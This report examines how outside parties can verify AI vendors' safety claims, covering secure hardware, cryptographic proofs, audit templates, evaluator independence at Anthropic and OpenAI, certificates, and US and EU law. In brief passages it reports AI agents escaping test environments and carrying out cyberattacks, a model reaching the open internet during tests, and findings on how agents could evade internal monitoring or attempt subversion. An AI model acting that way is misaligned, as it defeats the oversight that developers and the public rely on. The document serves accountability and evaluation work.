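In 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic took part in a small trial of this approach, using the old model GPT-2 and five rows of test data. The 2026 pilot used a commercial model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The nonprofit AVERI tested it on dangerous requests from the AILuminate benchmark that no model had processed before, and AVERI's staff judged the answers.

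The pilot still required a good deal of trust in Google. Some of the code that ran the model was proprietary, so AVERI could not inspect all of it. The enclave ran in Google's cloud, and a Google service signed and verified the attestation. Many of the paper's authors work for Google. They acknowledge these weaknesses and write that legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than the cost of computing does.

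The computing cost has fallen sharply. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, ran benchmarks on a small Llama model in an enclave that could not use a graphics processor. They paid $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments), about 48 times the $0.12 cost on an ordinary graphics processor. They also had to compress the model to fit it into memory, which lowered its share of correct answers on a general knowledge test from 58.9 percent to 51.4 percent.

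Newer graphics processors have their own enclaves. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a slowdown of 1 to 3 percent on well-configured machines, though with standard software it could reach 30 to 40 percent. They work for a company that specialises in confidential computing. They measured only speed and assumed that the protection works.

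That assumption can fail. Schnabl and colleagues cite several attacks that have broken earlier enclaves, and everyone involved has to trust the chip's maker. Repeating a test on chips from different makers would make a false result less likely, but it would also give thieves more chances to steal the model, since they would need to break only one enclave.

Schnabl and colleagues also propose a way to stop a provider from showing auditors a different model from the one its customers use. After the test, the provider would run the model for its customers in an enclave too, and each answer would come with a signed statement linking it to the tested model. A hospital could then confirm that its chatbot uses the tested version.

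### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof can replace trust in a chip maker with mathematics. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers it used. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, demonstrated that a company could use such proofs to show that a model with secret weights had reached a stated score. The procedure would look like this:

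1. The vendor publishes a short fingerprint that commits it to one set of weights without revealing them.
2. The checker supplies the test questions.
3. The vendor runs the model and returns each answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it.
4. The checker verifies the proofs and scores the answers.

The vendor sees the questions in step 2, so the checker has to treat them as used. An enclave avoids this problem.

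Many systems can check a proof in seconds or less, but producing one takes far longer than running the model. The table's first row comes from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a review by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026). The other two come from Solberg, who built Sable and describes Anthropic's FlashProve as a competing system. Each system ran on one graphics processor, but the types differed, so the speeds are only roughly comparable.

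| System | Largest model in these tests | Tokens proved per second | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | About 2.6 | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion parameters | About 44 | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion parameters, about 16 billion of them active per token | About 111 | Yes |

Proving an answer with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, which is too slow for most providers to do for every answer, but a safety test has far fewer answers to prove. Solberg puts the cost of proving a request of 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents, so 1,000 such test conversations would cost about $64 and take one graphics processor around 26 hours. However, Sable's proofs gradually leak information about the model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model, and recommends the current version for models whose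 weights are already public.

These proofs also require the model to use whole-number arithmetic, which changes its behaviour a little. Solberg's whole-number version had the same most likely next token as the original model 86.3 percent of the time. A proof about the whole-number version therefore doesn't apply to the original, and customers would have to use the whole-number version to benefit from it.

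Researchers have tried to reduce the computation needed for verification by checking only part of the model's calculation. In Anchuri and colleagues' proposed method, the provider locks in a record of the model's internal calculations, and the checker inspects a few randomly chosen paths through it. This cuts the time to make a proof from minutes to milliseconds. The method is good at catching a provider that used a substantially different model, but it doesn't guarantee that every step was right, and it reveals some information about the model. Song's system also checks only a sample, but it works with the arithmetic that commercial models already use. At its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass.

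### A verified test can still be a bad test

Sealed submission, secure hardware and cryptographic proof can all show that a particular system got a particular score on a particular test, but they don't improve the test. A cryptographic proof could confirm a score of 99.9 percent on questions that were far too easy. Somebody still has to judge whether the test cases cover the likely harms and whether the graders recognised dangerous answers. An on-site reviewer can consider both, but only if the review covers the test's design as well as its results.

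Keeping test questions secret makes this judgement harder for the public, because outsiders can't criticise what they haven't seen. A tester can reduce the problem by publishing a representative sample, or by releasing old questions once it has replaced them.

### Audit cards

A checker often has to start from a published report, so the report's contents decide how much of the work anyone can repeat. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard template for reports on AI evaluations. It asks for six kinds of information:

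- who the auditors were, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, and when the findings will be out of date
- how they carried out the evaluation and interpreted the scores
- what access, computing power, time and money they had
- how the auditors were chosen and paid, and any conflicts of interest
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can report an error

Auditors should also explain their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limits of their work. For the safety layer, the entry on access might read: "We tested version 2.3 for two weeks through the customer interface, with 5,000 queries and no view of the vendor's logs." A reader would then know that the auditors could not have learned of unpublished test runs.

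Staufer and colleagues compared their template with 20 evaluation reports on leading AI models, published by developers and outside organisations between 2023 and 2025. Most described, at least briefly, what the evaluators had tested and how. Only seven stated what access or resources the evaluators had, and only three covered the evaluators' selection, contracts or conflicts of interest. None stated the conditions under which its findings would expire. Governments and companies have given evaluators little reason to disclose more, since only two of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that the researchers examined called for reports to disclose the auditors' access and resources.

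The scores measure how fully a report describes an evaluation, so a careful description of a weak evaluation can score well. A report that says nobody reviewed it, and explains why, gets full marks for that item. The template takes time to complete, which may be hard for small organisations, and readers can't always confirm that the entries are true. It is also less detailed than a replicator needs, because it refers evaluators to more specialised checklists for the test procedure. A vendor that wants others to repeat its test would have to attach the prompts, settings, scoring code and raw outputs, or explain how a checker can get them in confidence.

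The expiry date may be the easiest omission to fix. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because AI products change so often. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. The report on the safety layer could limit its result to version 2.3 running on top of one named chatbot model. When the vendor releases version 2.4, or the chatbot's maker replaces the model, the hospital would know it needs a new test.

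## Who can verify a vendor's claims, and how independent are they?

A tester with full access to a product may still be unable to warn anyone that it fails. Suppose the vendor of the hypothetical safety layer pays a university laboratory to test it, picks the test cases and keeps the right to approve the report. Even if the laboratory's scientists worked carefully and honestly, a hospital that read the report would learn only what the vendor had allowed.

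### Five tests of independence

Nobody outside a company can examine its secrets without some cooperation from it, so independence is a matter of degree. A reader can judge it by asking five questions:

- Who pays? A laboratory that gets most of its income from one vendor risks a great deal by reporting a bad result. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company's own standard is that evaluators should hold no equity in it and should not depend on it financially or operationally.
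- Who chooses the scope? A vendor that designs the test can steer the checker away from the product's weak spots. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and to change course when problems emerge. OpenAI describes its outside testing as open-ended, with each team applying its own methods.
- Who can edit or delay the report? A company may reasonably correct a factual error or remove a trade secret. But if it can hold a report back until after the product launch, the warning comes too late for the first customers.
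- Do staff move between the two sides? An evaluator who hopes to work for the vendor next year has a reason to be gentle. Brundage and colleagues propose a waiting period for moves in either direction, though former employees also know where to look for problems.
- Can the checker say that the claim is false? This takes enough access to find out and the right to publish the answer.

METR used that right in its review of Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026. Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. In May, METR (2026) replied that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey with too few respondents and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of newer evidence, including its own tests.

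### The four AI Assurance Levels

How much an audit can establish also depends on how much the auditor has to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the leading developers:

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of one system | Much of what the company provides | Yes, as the best existing practice |
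| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Less of what the company states | Yes, as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Systems, processes and risks across the company | Less again | No |
| AAL-4 | The same, with enough evidence to detect deception | So little that the auditor can rule out any deception that matters | No |

They call AAL-1 the peak of current practice because most outside assessments in January 2026 used only public information and public products, though a few went further. OpenAI listed the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It gave outside assessors early versions of its model o3 as well as the final candidates for release. Such testers can measure how a model behaves, but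 they must take the company's word that customers will get the same version and that it is not holding back worse results.

The two highest levels require an auditor to consider that the company may be lying. The company's logs would not be enough, because someone could have deleted entries or run a test on computers the auditor doesn't know about. The auditor would need records that the company can't alter and a way to account for all its computing. Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs can so far meet only small parts of these needs. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend AAL-1 as a baseline, and ask governments, philanthropists and developers to pay for research into the rest.

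Some of the paper's 48 authors work at METR, Apollo Research, Transluce or UL Solutions, which conduct assessments and could gain from rules requiring more assessments. This potential conflict of interest is no reason to reject the scale, which makes it harder for an evaluator to present a shallow check as a deep one.

### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 seems to have gone beyond AAL-1. On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR "employee-like access". Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. But Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive information.

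METR had already begun one assessment in August. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

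METR was investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to find problems. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was making this research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. There, Anthropic said its estimate of just under 2 was more likely too high than too low, but that a true factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

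METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Only someone with access to the private version of the report could have compared it with the public one.

The public still can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but have to trust METR's judgement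 of it.

Anthropic gives its other evaluators, including the consulting company Accenture, less access and less freedom to publish. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic will pay directly for Accenture's evaluation work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

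This fits poorly with Anthropic's standard that an evaluator should not depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture has revenue of about $70 billion a year and could survive without Anthropic's money, but the managers of a billion-dollar project have a strong reason to keep the client happy. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, and said it was paying because neither exists yet.

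METR takes no fee, but its independence is also in dispute. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI.

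METR's two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show that it is willing to contradict the company, but it has also described the pressure to stay on good terms. In early 2026 it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which a company could leave at any point without the public finding out. The companies had no right to approve the public report. Even so, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that the evaluators sometimes left out an unflattering claim when it was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. They stand by their conclusions. Few evaluators admit to such omissions, but a reader still can't tell how many borderline criticisms METR dropped.

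### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Two months later OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the pledge. Transluce, a nonprofit, likewise writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

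Transluce published the terms of its review of OpenAI in unusual detail. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, reviewing the tests the company uses to detect deception and other misbehaviour in its models. OpenAI must approve the staff members and can refuse any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

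These terms give OpenAI a good deal of control, but they also make its use visible. Transluce plans to publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can also take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report. These measures do less to offset the ban on publishing results about internal models, because the public would still not learn of a serious problem in one unless OpenAI or the committee chose to disclose it.

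Apollo Research has a broader assignment. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Mowshowitz quotes two conditions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. This second condition prevents Apollo from publishing a misunderstanding as fact, but it also lets OpenAI delay the publication of information that only its employees have. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

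METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI chose the run, but METR would set its own priorities within it. METR had already published unfavourable findings about OpenAI in October, describing several ways an AI agent could avoid the company's internal monitoring. Goodfire, which studies the activity inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks more like contract work. All four agreements allow some publication, but according to OpenAI's announcement, the company can request delays.

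GovAI, a research centre unconnected to the GovAI Coalition of local governments, recommends more than either company has agreed to so far. Its *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* calls for continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising serious concerns. A six-week visit can establish how OpenAI's tests worked in December, but OpenAI could change them in February.

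### Government institutes

A government laboratory doesn't need a vendor's money. AISI is part of the British government's technology department, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, in the Commerce Department. AISI's report on Claude Mythos 5 shows it is willing to publish results that embarrass a developer.

Both institutes got most of their early access through voluntary agreements, so they too have a reason to stay on good terms with developers. Their governments also have other interests in the industry. In February 2025 the UK government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services on the same day it gave AISI its present name. In September 2025 CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance and security. The finding may well be right, but CAISI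 is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes exports of American AI.

AISI is not a regulator and has said it will not designate any system as safe. If a vendor advertises its product as "tested by AISI", that means only that a test took place, and a buyer would still need to ask for the result. The institutes also concentrate on the most capable models, so the maker of a small safety layer would probably wait a long time to have it tested.

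| Arrangement | Who pays | Who controls access | Power over the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR takes no fee; Anthropic provides free use of its models | Anthropic | Anthropic can redact non-public information but has no veto |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, which gives it less than METR | Accenture has less freedom to publish than METR |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing | OpenAI, which also approves the staff | OpenAI can request redactions and delays, and bars results on internal models |
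| Government institutes | Taxpayers | The developer, for unreleased models | Depends on the agreement |

METR and Transluce both refuse fees, so the strongest of these arrangements now differ less in payment than in what the evaluators may see and publish. In every case, the company decides whether to invite the evaluators back.

### What companies promise in advance

Many large developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies for handling severe risks. A framework can commit a company to outside checks before it knows whether the results will be favorable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, with Anthropic highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent.

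OpenAI scored 25 percent for its written commitments on third-party replication. In practice, it let several outside groups test o3 before release, but a company that invites testers without a commitment can stop whenever the results become inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks leave important decisions open with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on involving even an internal auditor.

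The scores depend on the researchers' judgement and on criteria that draw heavily on a risk framework from their own organisation, SaferAI. The standard is also high for a young industry, because it comes from industries with decades of accidents behind them. But a company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could close much of the gap with practices already in use. The study dates from December 2025, before the embedded assessments that began the following autumn.

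### Certificates for ordinary vendors

METR will rarely evaluate a vendor's safety layer, but the vendor can pay for a certificate. Most certificates cover how a company operates, not how well its product works.

An accounting firm issues a SOC 2 report under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The accountants examine a company's security controls and, if the company chooses, its controls on availability, processing, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. For example, the accountants might confirm that employees who left the company promptly lost access to hospital records, but they would not count how many dangerous answers the safety layer let through.

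ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how companies manage AI. A certification body checks that a company assesses the risks of its AI systems, gives named people responsibility for them and corrects problems it finds. The certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly visits. The standard sets no maximum failure rate, so one certified vendor could sell a filter that misses 0.1 percent of dangerous answers while another sells one that misses 10 percent. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained this certificate. A customer can infer that Anthropic has procedures for managing risk, but not how often Claude misbehaves.

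UL Solutions, a testing company best known for the safety marks on electrical goods, verifies individual marketing claims. The vendor can then display a mark with a code that customers can look up. Of these three services, this one comes closest to what a buyer needs, and it is the only one that concerns measured performance. But the vendor still pays and picks the claim. If UL verified that the layer "blocks 99.9 percent of the outputs in test set A", a hospital would still have to work out whether test set A resembled its patients.

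The buyer should check the scope of any of the three. A company might hold a certificate for its data centre or for last year's product and show the logo next to something the certificate doesn't cover.

### What financial auditing learned about who pays

The most common objection to private auditing is that the auditor works for the company it judges. Accountants have had this problem for much longer than AI evaluators. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, such as consulting. Enron's chief accounting officer had worked on the Enron audit when he was at Andersen. Andersen approved accounts that hid enormous debts, and both companies collapsed within two years.

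Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which left companies paying their own auditors but changed most of the other terms. Auditors can no longer sell many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit. A committee of the board hires the auditor, so the executives whose figures are under review don't make the choice. The partner in charge must be replaced after five years. A firm can't audit a company if one of the company's senior finance executives worked for the firm on that company's audit within the past year. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors and can bar them from auditing public companies.

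Brundage and colleagues borrow several of these ideas. They want AI auditors to disclose financial relationships and to work under standard terms, so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also propose a similar "auditor of auditors", which could withdraw an AI auditor's accreditation.

Inspection has not made all financial audits reliable. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion in about 46 percent of the audits they reviewed. The inspectors deliberately pick riskier audits, and the accounts themselves may still have been correct. But this figure is public, while nobody publishes a comparable one for AI evaluations.

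An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a more radical change. Factories there hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe how they changed the rules for about half of the factories in the study. Those factories were randomly assigned an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a common fund and knew that someone might repeat the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much the common fund alone contributed, but it does support Anthropic's view that pooled funding would be better than paying Accenture directly.

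An accountant can check a company's books against detailed rules on what counts as revenue or debt. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" AI risks is premature. She objects that AI companies do not yet make structured safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control.

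Evaluators have started to write down safety claims before checking them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a design in which evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's stated safety claims. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI covers four claims, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single clear attempt would refute that claim. If Apollo finds none, the strength of the conclusion will depend on how many records it searched and how many attempts its search would have missed, as it does when checking hospital summaries for severe errors.

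### Paperwork and easy promises

Auditors who work from a checklist may reward companies for having the right documents. A vendor could write an excellent policy on testing for dangerous answers, show it to the certification body and then test badly. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise", and propose letting auditors run their own tests and investigate whatever looks wrong. Checklists can still be useful, since a routine question about network settings might have caught the misconfiguration that let Claude onto the open internet during tests.

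Paris, Moon and Guo argued in 2026 that verifiability can undermine accountability. With the safety layer, for example, if hospitals give credit only for verified claims, the vendor has a reason to promise whatever is easiest to verify, such as a blocking rate on a fixed list of answers. It has little reason to promise anything about injuries to patients, which are harder to measure and partly outside its control. When a patient is harmed, the vendor can point to the verified figure and argue that it delivered everything it promised.

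Vague promises would not protect the patient either, since the vendor could deny having broken them. The hospital can avoid part of the problem by deciding for itself what the vendor must answer for. Its contract could require an independently checked blocking rate and oblige the vendor to investigate every serious injury and share the cost if its product was at fault. An auditor can check the blocking rate, but the hospital has to negotiate the other terms and be willing to enforce them.

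## What evidence does the law require behind a safety claim?

A regulator can demand to see the evidence behind a company's claim, while outside evaluators need the company's invitation. In the United States, a company must have adequate evidence for an objective advertising claim when it makes the claim. The FTC set out this duty, called substantiation, in a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn treatment and now applies it to AI products.

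The FTC can win a case by proving that a claim is false, which may mean testing the product. It can also win by showing that the company had no reasonable basis for the claim when it published it, even if the claim is true. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the complaint against Workado, the seller of the AI-text detector, alleged that the accuracy claim was false or misleading, or that the company had not substantiated it at the time.

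A company must have its evidence before it makes the claim. If the maker of the invented safety layer published its 99.9 percent figure in May and first tested the layer in June, it broke the rule in May, even if the June result was also 99.9 percent. The FTC may consider later evidence when it decides whether a case is worth bringing, but the June test can't serve as the basis the maker needed in May.

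The rule does not set a fixed amount of evidence. Under its 1984 policy statement on advertising substantiation, the FTC weighs, among other things, the harm a false claim could do, the cost of testing and what experts in the field would expect. It requires strong evidence for claims about disease. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order that required POM Wonderful to have at least one randomised trial before claiming that its pomegranate products treat or prevent a disease. The court rejected a blanket requirement of two trials.

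A company that advertises a particular kind of evidence must have at least that evidence, so the specimen vendor needs records of 10,000 simulated conversations. The company must also have evidence for what a reasonable buyer would infer from the claim. A hospital might well take "99.9%" as a promise about real patients, and the vendor would then need evidence that its simulation predicts how the layer performs with them. The rule covers whitepapers and product pages as well as advertisements, and it can protect organisations, such as the schools and hospitals among Evolv's customers, as well as individuals.

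### Measurable claims and mere praise

A claim is objective if evidence could show it to be true or false. "Blocks 99.9% of harmful outputs" and "ranks first on a public safety benchmark" are both objective. "AI you'll love" is puffery, meaning praise that no reasonable buyer takes as a statement of fact. The FTC generally does not challenge puffery.

The word "safest" could be puffery or a factual claim, depending on what surrounds it. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery by itself, but became a factual claim when the company ran it alongside misleading comparisons of its sauce and dough with Pizza Hut's. Papa John's still won, because Pizza Hut had not shown that the comparisons affected what people bought. By the same reasoning, a vendor that puts "the safest AI assistant" above a table of benchmark scores probably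 has to support the claim.

### What the AI orders require

The settlement with Workado forbids the company to advertise how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence". That evidence must be sufficient in quantity, quality and timeliness. The proposed order also required Workado to:

- keep the evidence it relies on
- post a description of the evidence on its website within a day of making a claim
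- email customers about the settlement
- send the FTC compliance reports for several years.

The posted description is the most useful of these to outsiders, who otherwise have no right to see what the company holds. The order lasts 20 years, with some exceptions.

IntelliVision's order, which covers face recognition, is more specific about testing. Qualified people must carry out the tests objectively, using methods that experts generally accept. The company must record the dates, methods and results, along with the number of images and the number of different people in them. It must also keep any information that contradicts the results, which makes it harder to run ten tests and keep only the best result. However, the records go to the FTC and not to the public.

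The orders set no minimum sample size or maximum error rate, and they don't require an outside tester. They also don't specify how closely the test cases must resemble the customers' own, or how soon a company must retest after an update. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) concludes that the standards for AI claims are still developing, but will probably require information about a model's training and testing. A requirement to use methods that experts accept is also hard to apply where experts haven't agreed on any, as Pieces Technologies argued about errors in clinical summaries.

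Both orders came from settlements, so they bind only the companies that signed them, though other companies' lawyers study them closely. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, and Workado paid nothing. Crowell & Moring put the maximum penalty for each later breach of the order at $53,088.

DoNotPay, which sold what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", paid $193,000 to settle an FTC complaint. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's answers were as good as a human lawyer's. The complaint rested largely on this lack of testing, so the FTC did not have to find customers who had lost in court because of bad advice.

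### State consumer law

Every state has a consumer protection law, and many let the attorney general seek fines for a first offence. California's unfair-competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, which can become a large sum if a court counts each customer as a separate violation. Texas used its law to make Pieces either explain its metrics or get an independent auditor to support them.

An ordinary customer may find it harder than the state to challenge a safety claim. California's attorney general can order a company to produce the evidence for an advertising claim. But in 2003 a California appeals court held that private parties suing under the state's false advertising law must prove that the claim is false. A California hospital that doubted the 99.9 percent claim could not win such a case just by showing that the vendor had never run a test. It would do better to include a right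 to see the test results in its contract.

A group of state attorneys general also sued OpenAI, one of the largest developers, on October 14, 2026, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot, Axios reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). California filed its own suit in November over OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and sandboxes. The claims in both suits are still allegations.

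### The FTC's 2026 investigation

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over potential risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Two weeks later it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. It requested marketing materials and documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

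On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). An FTC spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but gave no details.

Both companies have reported incidents in which their AI agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. The FTC uses subpoenas to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit, so a subpoena is neither an accusation nor a finding that either company misled anyone about such risks. Investigators could compare the marketing materials with the incident records to see whether what a company told customers matched what it knew at the time.

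The investigation also has a political setting. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump set up to deal with AI. Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably keep receiving disproportionate government scrutiny. The subpoenas alone don't show whether the scrutiny is disproportionate.

### What companies tell investors

Anthropic also told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to how it designs its models. Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose major risks and must not make materially false or misleading statements. A statement is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important.

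The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, found that Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company then listed on Nasdaq, broke this rule with claims about an AI product. Presto sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants, and claimed that one version eliminated the need for people to take them. The SEC found that the vast majority of orders through that version needed human help, and that Presto had failed to disclose that another company owned and operated the speech recognition in an earlier version. Presto settled in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it to stop such violations but imposed no fine, taking into account Presto's cooperation and poor finances.

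Presto's claim was about performance, but a claim about safety can be just as important to investors. A model that attacks another company's computers can bring lawsuits, delay the next release and drive away customers, all of which affect the value of the developer's shares. The anti-fraud rules also apply outside financial filings, so a misleading system card or blog post can break them if investors could be expected to rely on it.

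Anthropic became subject to more of these rules when it sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026 (Associated Press, "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever"). If the document that registers such shares contains a false statement, investors can hold the company liable without proving that it intended to deceive them. US law protects many forecasts by listed companies from private lawsuits, but not forecasts made in an initial public offering.

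Phrasing a claim as an opinion offers only limited protection. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court gave the example of a company that writes "We believe our conduct is lawful" without consulting a lawyer. Investors would assume the company had some reasonable basis for saying so, and the statement could mislead them even if the belief was sincere. "We believe our model is safe" could mislead in the same way if the company had barely tested the model.

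Investor documents can therefore help a buyer reading a whitepaper. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic's prospectus warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots and of possible real-world consequences from errors or misalignment in autonomous systems. Companies have an incentive to list every conceivable danger in a prospectus, because a warning protects them if things go wrong. Still, a buyer can ask a vendor why a risk appears in its prospectus but not in its whitepaper.

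### Rules for developers' own safety documents

California and the European Union regulate the safety documents of large AI developers directly. The EU's AI Act sets general duties, and a code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers one accepted way to meet them.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk" (presumed above 10^25 operations) |
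| Documents | A public report with each new model; the largest developers also publish a safety framework | Under the code, a safety framework and model reports for the EU's AI Office, which the public mostly doesn't see |
| Outside evaluation | Optional, but the largest developers must disclose how far they used it | The code requires it for models with systemic risk, with two exceptions |
| False statements | Forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Allows fines for incorrect or misleading answers to the European Commission's requests for information |
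| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Duties began in August 2025; the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026 |

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and forbids them to misstate their compliance. If a company's framework promises a certain test before every release, skipping the test can be a violation. Only the state attorney general can sue to collect fines. Unlike the substantiation rule, the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An earlier version would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

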